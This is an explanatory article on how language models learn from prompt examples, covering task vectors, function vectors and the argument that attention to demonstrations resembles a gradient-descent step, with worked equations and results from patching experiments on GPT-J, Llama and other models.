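# Task vectors and state vectors in in-context learning, and whether they act like parameters trained by gradient descent

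## In-context learning, transformer layers and gradient descent

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with its output. The prompt ends with a query, a new input whose output the model must supply. *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the prompt "gaot → goat, sakne → snake, brid →", which a model can complete with "bird" even though the prompt contains no instruction to unscramble anything.

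A neural network normally learns by changing its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In in-context learning, the weights stay the same and demonstrations are added before the query, yet the model behaves as if someone had trained it. Since 2023, several research groups have shown that a vector, or list of numbers, can capture much of this effect. They read the vector from inside the model during a run with demonstrations and insert it into another run, where the model then does the task. Researchers disagree about what the vector is. It may be something like parameters trained by gradient descent on the demonstrations, an identifier of a task the model already knew, or a weighted blend of the examples.

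This disagreement predates the work on task vectors and state vectors. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model on unscrambling words like "gaot", in which the first and last letters stay put and the others change places. GPT-3 recovered 2.28% of the words with only an instruction, 8.62% with one demonstration and 15.1% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took the rise as a sign that the model learns the task at the moment of use, since scrambled words are unlikely to occur in its training text. They could not confirm this, though a search for overlaps turned up mostly palindromes such as "kayak" and other trivial cases. For translation, they thought GPT-3 must have learned the task in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, so the demonstrations mainly indicate which task is wanted. They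 placed tasks on a spectrum between these two cases and left open where most of them sit.

### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and the other models in this literature. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026, *PatchLens*). The model maps each token to a vector and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and selects the next token from that distribution.

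In the unscrambling prompt, the last token is the arrow after "brid". Any information from the demonstrations that affects the answer "bird" must reach that arrow by the last layer, so experimenters often read and insert vectors there.

A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the state of the last token after layer $\ell$ as

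$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state after the previous layer, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward part.

Attention is what carries information from one token to another. Each head multiplies the hidden states by weight matrices of its own and so obtains a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query vector $q$ with the key vector $k_i$ of each token that it can read, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the value vectors $v_i$ with those weights:

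$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}.$$

If the scaled scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.88 and 0.12. One further matrix maps the result into the hidden state. (A head's query vector is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt. The two names just happen to coincide.)

The attention heads of a language model can read only the current token and earlier ones. At the arrow after "gaot", they can therefore read "gaot" and the arrow itself, while at the arrow after "brid" they can read both demonstrations and the query.

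The feed-forward part works on each token separately. In the version of Vaswani and colleagues it computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

which means: multiply by a matrix, add a bias, set negative numbers to zero, then multiply by a second matrix and add a second bias. A bias is a fixed vector that the layer adds whatever the input. Later models vary the details. GPT-J, for one, runs attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), so its feed-forward part does not use the attention output of the same layer.

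The model's matrices and biases are its parameters, loosely called its weights. Training sets them, and an ordinary run doesn't change them. Hidden states, keys, values and attention outputs are activations, which the model computes anew for every prompt. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, a run uses only the pretrained weights and the text of the prompt. Since the weights are fixed, any information from the demonstrations must be in the activations.

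Patching is a way to find out which activations matter. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the saved state was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) formally defines patching as a run in which the model computes its activations in the usual order, except that it uses the substitute value at the chosen location and continues from there.

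Patching can also transfer a task, for example by inserting a hidden state from a run with "gaot → goat" in the prompt into a run on "brid →" alone. Todd and colleagues add a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the original content stays in place. Both methods show what a vector does after insertion, but neither alone shows how the model arrived at it.

### A gradient step on a linear layer

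Gradient descent trains a network in small steps, each of which changes the parameters in the direction that most quickly lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. The simplest case is a linear layer $y = Wx$, where $x$ is the input vector and the matrix $W$ holds the parameters. Take the loss $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\lVert y - t\rVert^2$, with $t$ the target. Its gradient with respect to the output is $y - t$. Its gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $(y-t)\,x^{T}$, the matrix in which row $i$, column $j$ holds component $i$ of $y-t$ times component $j$ of $x$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

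$$W_{\text{new}} = W + e\,x^{T}, \qquad e = -\eta\,(y - t).$$

The change in the weights is an error vector times an input vector. Li and colleagues state this for an arbitrary loss $\mathcal{L}$, where the error vector is $e = -\eta\,\nabla_y \mathcal{L}$. They call $e$ the back-propagated error.

Some numbers make this concrete. Let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, $x = (1, 2)$, $t = (3, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The layer outputs $y = (1, 2)$, so $y - t = (-2, 2)$ and $e = (0.2, -0.2)$. The step changes the weights by

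$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ -0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the new weights the same input yields $(2, 1)$, halfway to the target, and the loss falls from 4 to 1.

For any input $q$, the step adds $\Delta W q = e\,(x \cdot q)$ to the output. This is the vector $e$ scaled by the dot product of $q$ and the training input $x$. For $q = (2, -1)$ the dot product is zero, so the step has no effect. Because its outputs all lie along one direction, $\Delta W$ is called a rank-one matrix. In a batch, each training example contributes one outer product, and the total change is $\sum_i e_i x_i^{T}$. Attention without its softmax also yields a sum of stored vectors, each scaled by a dot product with the current input. The argument that in-context learning resembles gradient descent starts from this similarity.

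If the layer also has a bias, so that $y = Wx + b$, the same step changes $b$ by $e$, without multiplying it by the input. This change in the bias shifts every output by the same vector.

### What "acting like trained parameters" can mean

The claim that a vector acts like trained parameters can mean that it can be reused like them, that it has the same form, or that it arises in the same way. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

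In the weakest sense, a task vector acts like a parameter if it can be reused, meaning that the model computes it once from the demonstrations and it then works for any query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, call their vector the parameter of a function in this sense. They compare it to $\theta$ in a linear classifier $h(x;\theta) = \theta \cdot x$, where fixing $\theta$ fixes the rule for every $x$. They propose that in-context learning also has two parts. One maps the demonstrations $S$ to a vector $\theta(S)$ without using the query, and the other computes the answer $f(x;\theta)$ from the query $x$ and the vector, without further access to the demonstrations. They point out that this separation is not guaranteed, because attention can reach both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. An experimenter can test it by extracting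 the vector with one query and patching it into a run with another. The vector comes from a forward pass, an ordinary run of the model, without fine-tuning.

A stronger claim, about form, is that the effect of the vector, or of the prompt behind it, can be written as a change of weights or biases, so that a model with altered parameters and no demonstrations would give the same output. Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state is close to changing a bias, except that a bias acts on every token and the added vector acts on only one. Showing this equivalence is mostly algebra. It matters more whether one change of weights works for all queries, because "parameters" that had to change with each query would lack the reusability that makes trained parameters useful.

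The strongest claim is that a gradient rule produced the vector. Li and colleagues claim this, at least in their wording. They conclude that attention outputs count as parameters trained by gradient descent on the demonstrations, though their derivation uses an approximation that leaves out the softmax.

The worked example shows that a weight change can have the same form as a gradient step without being one. If we keep $x = (1, 2)$ but replace $e$ with $(5, 5)$, the product $e\,x^{T}$ is still a rank-one matrix that can be added to $W$, but the output changes from $(1, 2)$ to $(26, 27)$ and the loss rises from 4 to 629. In a gradient step, $e$ must come from the derivative of a loss. Someone who claims that a model performs gradient descent on its demonstrations must therefore explain what provides the error signal, which is some quantity inside the model that depends on how far its current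 outputs are from the demonstrated ones.

The rival accounts also differ mainly on where the vector comes from. If it is an identifier for a task such as "unscramble the word", the demonstrations only select a task that the model learned in pretraining. If it is a blend of the examples, attention mixes vectors from the examples without calculating an error, unlike gradient descent. An identifier would work on any query, and a blend might too. Either could shift a hidden state much as a bias does. High accuracy after patching is therefore evidence that the vector can be reused, but it is consistent with all three accounts.

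### The other "task vector"

The term "task vector" has an older meaning that invites confusion. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task, which means training it further, and then subtract the old weights from the new:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Adding $\tau$ to the pretrained weights gives the fine-tuned model, while subtracting it makes the pretrained model worse at the task. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting $\tau$ from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

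Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they borrowed the name "task vector", which already referred to a difference between model weights. They use it for a hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt, and this is what the term means in work on in-context learning. A difference of weights has one number per parameter, so about seven billion for a model such as Llama-2-7B, while the hidden state of one token in the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 has 4,096. The older usage is still current, for instance in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), so a search for the term finds both literatures. Training produces the weight difference by construction, but a link between the hidden state and gradient descent has to be shown, and confusing the two would mean assuming that link.

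### Llama-2-7B and GPT-J-6B

Patching requires access to a model's internals, so most of this research uses models whose weights anyone can download. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J-6B, which EleutherAI released in 2021, and Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They chose these models for their moderate size, openness and ability to learn in context. Todd and colleagues also used both. They report that GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each and was trained on 402 billion tokens, and that Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

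Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Even GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, twenty-five times as many as Llama-2-7B. Todd and colleagues found similar effects in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is some evidence that the effects persist at larger scale within one family of models, but doesn't show whether they persist in the much larger and more heavily trained systems that came later.

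## How a prompt is compressed into one vector

Hendel and colleagues place the boundary between their two parts of in-context learning at a layer $L$. The first $L$ layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into $\theta$, and the remaining layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$. If $T([S,x])$ is the model's answer to the whole prompt, the claim is that

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S),$$

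with $\mathcal{A}$ for the learning step and $f$ for the application step. Each value of $\theta$ gives one function of $x$. Learning theorists call such a set of functions a hypothesis class, and on this view in-context learning selects one member of it.

A transformer could in principle have answered queries without condensing the prompt's examples into a rule. For instance, it could have worked like a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar stored example for each query and so needs the examples every time.

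### Extracting and patching a task vector

Hendel and colleagues use, as one example, a prompt about the colours of fruit and vegetables, "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To obtain $\theta$, they run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer $L$. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with $\theta$. The later layers use this state to compute the answer, which should be "Yellow".

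The first prompt uses a dummy query because, with "Corn" in its place, the arrow's hidden state might already have contained "Yellow", and patching would then only have copied the answer. The second run leaves out the demonstrations so that the later layers can't attend to them. Hendel and colleagues also tried the more direct method of blocking the arrow's attention to the query during extraction, but this performed poorly.

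After the patch, the arrow's hidden state contains no information about corn and may still contain some about plums. The later layers must get the real query by attending to the token "Corn", which the patch leaves unchanged. So $\theta$ is only a small part of what computes the answer. It determines which task the pretrained weights above layer $L$ perform, and those weights do most of the computation.

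Hendel and colleagues chose the layer $L$ by trying different layers and picking the one with the best accuracy on a development set, which is a batch of examples set aside for such choices. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, even though these models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. Presumably, the arrow's representation contains too little information from the demonstrations before that layer, and too few layers remain to use the vector after it, but the accuracy curves alone don't prove this.

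### How much accuracy survives

The test covered 18 tasks of four kinds: manipulating letters and lists, translating single words, changing the form of a word, and recalling facts such as a country's capital. Every answer was a single token. Besides the three LLaMA models, Hendel and colleagues used GPT-J and three sizes of Pythia, a suite of models for research on training and scale.

Patching kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the models reached only 10–20% accuracy when given the query alone. In LLaMA 13B, average accuracy across the 18 tasks was 0.87 with demonstrations, 0.79 with the patched vector and 0.15 with neither.

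There are some odd differences between tasks that the averages don't show. With demonstrations, GPT-J scores 100% on converting letters to uppercase and to lowercase. With the patched vector, it scores 94% on uppercase but only 46% on lowercase. Pythia 2.8B falls from 76% with demonstrations to 26% with the vector on English-to-Spanish translation. GPT-J does better with the vector when naming the next letter of the alphabet, scoring 100% against 86% with demonstrations. The split into $\mathcal{A}$ and $f$ is therefore a good approximation for most of these tasks but a bad one for a few.

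### Two tasks in conflict

These results show what the model can do without the demonstrations. In an ordinary run, the demonstrations are present, and the later layers might rely on them instead of the vector. To test this, Hendel and colleagues kept the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of another task with the same kind of input.

| Demonstrations (task A) | Patched vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no patch | Accuracy on B, with patch |
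|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the vector's task, even though its later layers could still attend to demonstrations of the other task. Hendel and colleagues conclude that its output depends mainly on $\theta$ and little on those demonstrations.

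The row about lists is weaker evidence than it looks. Without demonstrations, LLaMA 7B already returns the first item of a list 87% of the time and LLaMA 30B 96% of the time, so in some models the vector might only need to erase the "last item" task. The other two rows don't have this problem, because the models almost never produce uppercase letters or gerunds without demonstrations. But the test covers only three pairs of tasks, and in two of them about a fifth of the answers did not follow the vector.

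### What can be read from the vector

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should change little when the demonstrations change. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries for each one. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks. In a two-dimensional plot, each task formed its own cluster, and clusters for related tasks were near each other.

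A reusable parameter needs this stability, but the clusters aren't enough to determine how the model produces the vector. The vector would be stable whether it identified the task or consisted of parameters that gradient descent had fitted to different samples of the same rule.

Because the model computes its next-token probabilities from a hidden state, an experimenter can also feed $\theta$ directly into that last step and list the most probable tokens. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for French-to-English translation include "English" and "translate", and those for the previous-letter task include "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words occurred in the prompts. The lists also contain many unrelated tokens, such as "Mason" in the first and "Stuart" in the second.

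The other models' vectors are harder to read. GPT-J's vector for the same translation task yields "other", "name" and "the", and Pythia 12B's yields "in" and "and". For the gerund task, GPT-J's vector yields gerunds ("getting", "storing", "working"), which indicate the kind of answer but don't name the task. Patching also works in GPT-J and Pythia, so a vector can evidently work without containing a readable name for the task.

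### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues found a related vector at about the same time, but they began by asking which attention heads bring the task to the last token. They first averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J while it processed a single new word, the model produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. They then searched for the part of the hidden state that matters, using causal mediation analysis, which tests components one at a time for their effect on the answer.

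1. Run the model on 100 prompts for a task $t$, each with ten correct demonstrations, and average the output of every head at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, call this average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Write further prompts and shuffle the outputs among the inputs, so that "hot" might stand next to "small". The format and vocabulary stay the same, but the examples no longer follow a rule.
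3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:
$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big).$$
4. Repeat this for every head, average the rise over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.
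5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task. The sum is the function vector:
$$v_t = \sum_{\text{top heads}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

Todd and colleagues use the vector by adding $v_t$ to the hidden state of the last token in a new run, usually about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 11 in Llama-2-7B).

The vector is built from the outputs of 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama-2-70B. The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Each head has a small effect alone, and the strongest one in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.05 on average. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, such as "cold" in "hot → cold".

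Todd and colleagues report accuracy only on queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so a score of 57.5% means that the vector recovers a little over half of those correct answers. The percentages below are averages over six tasks.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | Query alone | Query alone, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
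| Llama-2-70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vector works far better when the prompt contains examples, even misleading ones. The examples show the model the format and the sort of word to produce, so the vector only has to supply the rule. When the prompt contains only the query, accuracy varies widely by task. In one set of runs on GPT-J, it ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capital cities. On 34 further tasks, query-only accuracy averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama-2-70B. For a few tasks, including synonyms and the sport an athlete plays, the vector had hardly any effect on GPT-J.

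### More than a push towards certain words

Todd and colleagues show that a function vector can do more than shift one word to another by a fixed offset, in the way that adding a "capital city" offset to the vector for "France" might land near "Paris". A single function vector produces antonyms in both directions, which a fixed offset cannot do. If an offset $v$ turned every word into its opposite, then $\text{big} + v = \text{small}$ and $\text{small} + v = \text{big}$, so $2v = 0$ and the offset would do nothing. Another function vector continues cycles, giving "Monday" after "Sunday" and "a" after "z".

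Many function vectors decode to words of the right kind, such as past-tense verbs for the past-tense task. To test whether the vectors work only by making such words more likely, Todd and colleagues built new ones that decode to the same top 100 words with nearly the same probabilities. When the prompt contained only the query, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one. Matching the probabilities of the entire vocabulary raised accuracy to 39.6%, but for capital cities the same procedure reached only 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the original.

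Function vectors work when inserted in the early and middle layers but have almost no effect in roughly the last third of the model. The vector therefore seems to trigger the middle layers to carry out the task, much as $\theta$ depends on the layers above it. A vector that directly promoted words should still work near the output.

### Transfer to other formats

Todd and colleagues extracted the vectors from prompts that mark each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:", then tested them on twenty other templates, such as "Input:" and "Output:". When the prompt contained only the query, GPT-J's average accuracy was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, though accuracy varied a lot between templates.

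The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x within five tokens 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector and 0.3% of the time without it. With the English-to-French vector, the model sometimes wrote the rest of its text in French, so the vector's effect can extend beyond the one-word task in the demonstrations.

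Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors depend on the prompt's format, so they represent concepts less abstractly than this had led some researchers to think. They extracted function vectors for seven concepts in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from English word pairs, word pairs in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, vectors from word pairs were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from the same format were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

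This affects the model's output when it uses the vectors. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B was given a few antonyms, then two English-to-French translations, and then the query "salty". Without intervention, it favoured the French translation. An antonym vector from English word pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French word pairs made the beginnings of French antonyms more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions mainly made an opening bracket more likely, which began each answer in that format.

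Todd and colleagues may have seen good transfer because their twenty templates differed mostly in labels and punctuation. Multiple choice, by contrast, changes the form of the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept whatever the format. Vectors built from those heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases. However, in all four models, the top five heads by this measure included none of the top five by causal effect. The more abstract vectors produced smaller gains when the formats matched, and they had very little effect on a query alone. The heads that drive in-context learning therefore seem to carry the task together with its format.

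### Adding tasks together

If function vectors encode tasks, it might be possible to combine them by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this on lists of countries such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One vector makes the model copy the first item (Italy), another gives the first item's capital (Rome), and a third copies the last item (France). They combined the three to get the last item's capital:

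$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

In GPT-J, the combined vector answered "Paris"-type questions correctly 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly for this task and 32% for ten demonstrations. In Llama-2-13B, the combined vector did worst, at 37%, compared with 73% for the extracted vector and 86% for demonstrations. In Llama-2-70B, both vectors exceeded 90%. The combined vector failed at translating the last item into French in every model. Even in Llama-2-70B it reached only 17%, compared with 84% for demonstrations. The arithmetic works for some pairs of tasks in some models, and there is no obvious rule for predicting which.

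### Replacing and adding

A task vector and a function vector have the same length, 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, but different contents. The task vector is the whole hidden state of one token in one run, so it includes what the feed-forward parts wrote there and possibly a trace of the dummy query. The function vector includes only what ten heads wrote, averaged over a hundred prompts, which should cancel most of what is specific to a single query. (The state vector of Li and colleagues, by contrast, keeps the attention outputs of several layers separate.)

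They also enter the new run differently. The task vector replaces the arrow's hidden state at the layer it came from, while the function vector adds the outputs of all ten heads at a single layer. Some of those heads sit well above layer 9 in GPT-J, one in layer 24, so the model receives their output earlier than it normally would. Todd and colleagues got similar peak accuracy when they added each head's average output at its own layer, so the earlier timing doesn't matter much.

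When GPT-J was given only the query, adding the average hidden state gave 9.5% accuracy, against 57.5% for adding the function vector. Hendel and colleagues instead replace the hidden state with a similar one and keep most of the accuracy. Interference between an added hidden state and the one already there could explain this difference, but the two papers also use different tasks, prompts and layers.

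Averaging is the most important difference between task vectors and function vectors for the comparison with gradient descent. A task vector comes from one small set of demonstrations, as trained parameters would come from one training set. A function vector is averaged over a hundred prompts with ten demonstrations each, so it can show that the model represents the task, but not what the model learned from any particular set of examples.

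### Selecting heads without causal mediation

Causal mediation takes many runs, because every head needs its own patched run on every shuffled prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a cheaper way to choose the heads. They first estimate what a head would write at a token of type $s$ if it knew only how tokens behave on average:

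$$\hat z_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t).$$

Here $P_{st}$ is the head's average attention from tokens of type $s$ to tokens of type $t$ in a large body of text, and $v(c_t)$ is the vector the head computes from the average hidden state of tokens of type $t$. This estimate is called the mean field.

Their prompts end in a colon ("hot: cold, fast: slow, good:"). For each head, they average its actual output at the last colon over the prompts of a task and subtract the estimate for colons:

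$$r = \overline{z}_{\text{task}} - \hat z_{\text{colon}}.$$

The length of $r$ measures how much the head's output differs from its usual output at a colon, so a long $r$ means the head is responding to this prompt. Adler and colleagues pick the ten heads with the longest $r$, and they can insert the sum of these differences instead of the raw outputs. Once the averages for ordinary text are available, the method needs one run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

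In GPT-J, the method that needs less compute works as well as the one that needs more. Across three tasks, it chose four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues chose, and the two methods' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable when the model was given only the query. Accuracy on antonyms was 84–86% under every combination of heads and vectors. Ten randomly chosen heads gave an accuracy of at most 1%.

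In Google's Gemma-2-2B, only two or three of the ten heads chosen by each method were the same. The table gives the accuracy Adler and colleagues measured on the query alone.

| Task | Causal heads, raw outputs | Causal heads, differences | Mean-field heads, raw outputs | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
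| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Neither method is better overall. For the past tense, heads in layers 12–15 and a mostly separate set in layers 6–9 can each transfer the task, so a task doesn't have a unique function vector. For capitals and currencies, the mean-field heads are nearly useless, so a head can depart strongly from its usual behaviour on a task without carrying the information that later layers need. Part of the gap on capitals depends on how the vectors are inserted into the model. When Adler and colleagues inserted each head's output at its own layer, the mean-field heads' score rose to about 20%, still far below the causal heads' score of about 90%.

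The much smaller GPT-2 gives a different result. With the difference vector for capitals, it named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but only one was correct, and that was by chance. Here the vector conveyed the type of answer but not the mapping from country to capital. An experiment that only checked whether the model named a city would have missed this.

### How the vector forms

For many simple tasks, a single vector is enough for a model to do much of what it would do with the demonstrations, even on queries that weren't used to make the vector. Hendel and colleagues limit this claim to tasks like the ones they studied and expect that more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

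Showing that the task vector is sufficient does little to explain where it comes from, since $\mathcal{A}$ is only a name for whatever happens in the first $L$ layers at the arrow. Hendel and colleagues say that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the task vector. Causal mediation traces the task one step earlier by identifying heads that deliver it and showing that they read mostly from the outputs of the demonstrations. But it doesn't show how the hidden state at "cold" came to reflect that "cold" is the opposite of "hot".

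Hendel and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies of small transformers trained from scratch on problems such as linear regression, where the learning algorithm that emerges resembles gradient descent. Researchers in those studies know in advance which parameters the algorithm should fit. The equivalent parameters in a language model are unknown, and $\theta$ is a candidate for them. Neither of the 2023 experiments looked for the error signal that gradient descent would need.

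## The case that the vector resembles parameters trained by gradient descent

Li and colleagues propose that the value vectors of the demonstration tokens act as the error signal, and that the key vectors of the same tokens act as the training inputs. Their argument rests on algebra that Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace to a 1964 result about the perceptron, an early neural network.

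Suppose gradient descent has trained a linear layer that started with weights $W_0$. Each training input $x_t$ has added an outer product $e_t x_t^T$, so for a new input $q$ the layer outputs

$$Wq = W_0 q + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t\cdot q).$$

The sum on the right is attention without its softmax, with the training inputs as keys, the errors as values, and the new input as the query. Irie and colleagues call this the dual form of the layer. The dual form keeps every training example in memory, which makes it impractical for ordinary use, but it shows which examples contributed to an output.

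Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, reversed the argument by suggesting that if a trained linear layer is a form of attention, then attention to demonstrations might be a form of trained linear layer. Li and colleagues base the state vector on this idea.

### The derivation

Consider one attention head at the last arrow of a prompt. Let the columns of $X'$ be the hidden states of the demonstration tokens, and those of $X$ the hidden states of the query and the last arrow. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn hidden states into keys and values, and $q$ is the arrow's query vector. The head's output is

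$$a = W_V[X';X]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^T q}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $[X';X]$ means the two sets of columns side by side. The first step is to drop the softmax and the scaling by $\sqrt d$:

$$a \approx W_V[X';X]\,(W_K[X';X])^T q.$$

This product is a sum over tokens, so it splits into a part for the query and a part for the demonstrations:

$$a \approx \Big(\underbrace{W_V X (W_K X)^T}_{W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}} + W_V X'(W_K X')^T\Big)\, q.$$

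The subscript ZSL stands for zero-shot learning. Dai and colleagues treat $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ as the initial parameters, because $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\,q$ is what the head would output if the prompt contained no demonstrations. The other part is a sum of outer products, one for each demonstration token, with values $v_i = W_V x'_i$ and keys $k_i = W_K x'_i$:

$$a \approx \Big(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\, q.$$

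A gradient step on a batch changes a linear layer by $\sum_i e_i x_i^T$. If the keys count as the training inputs and the values as the errors, the two sums have the same form, and

$$a \approx (W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{GD}})\, q.$$

Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients", since the model computes them in a forward pass and not by back-propagation.

The derivation assumes nothing about the task or the pretrained weights, so it applies to any head in any layer. It also fits the way trained parameters are reused across queries. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the demonstrations are the same whatever query follows them. In the linear approximation, the demonstrations therefore fix one matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^T$ that works for every query. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) uses the same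 split to separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the query.

### A small example

Let $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} = 0$, and let there be two demonstration tokens with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Then

$$\sum_i v_i k_i^T = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

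For the query vector $(1,0)$, the output is $(1,0)$. The query matches the first key and is orthogonal to the second, so it retrieves only the first value.

Restoring the softmax, still without the scaling, turns the scores 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is about $(0.73, 0.54)$. The second value, which did not affect the linear output, now supplies the whole second component.

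### What dropping the softmax costs

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, while the weights in the linear form can be any numbers. The table below shows how the outputs diverge when the example changes slightly.

| Change to the example | Linear form | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.54) |
| Query doubled to (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.88, 0.24) |
| Query reversed to (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.27, 1.46) |
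| Each demonstration token repeated | (2, 0) | (0.73, 0.54) |

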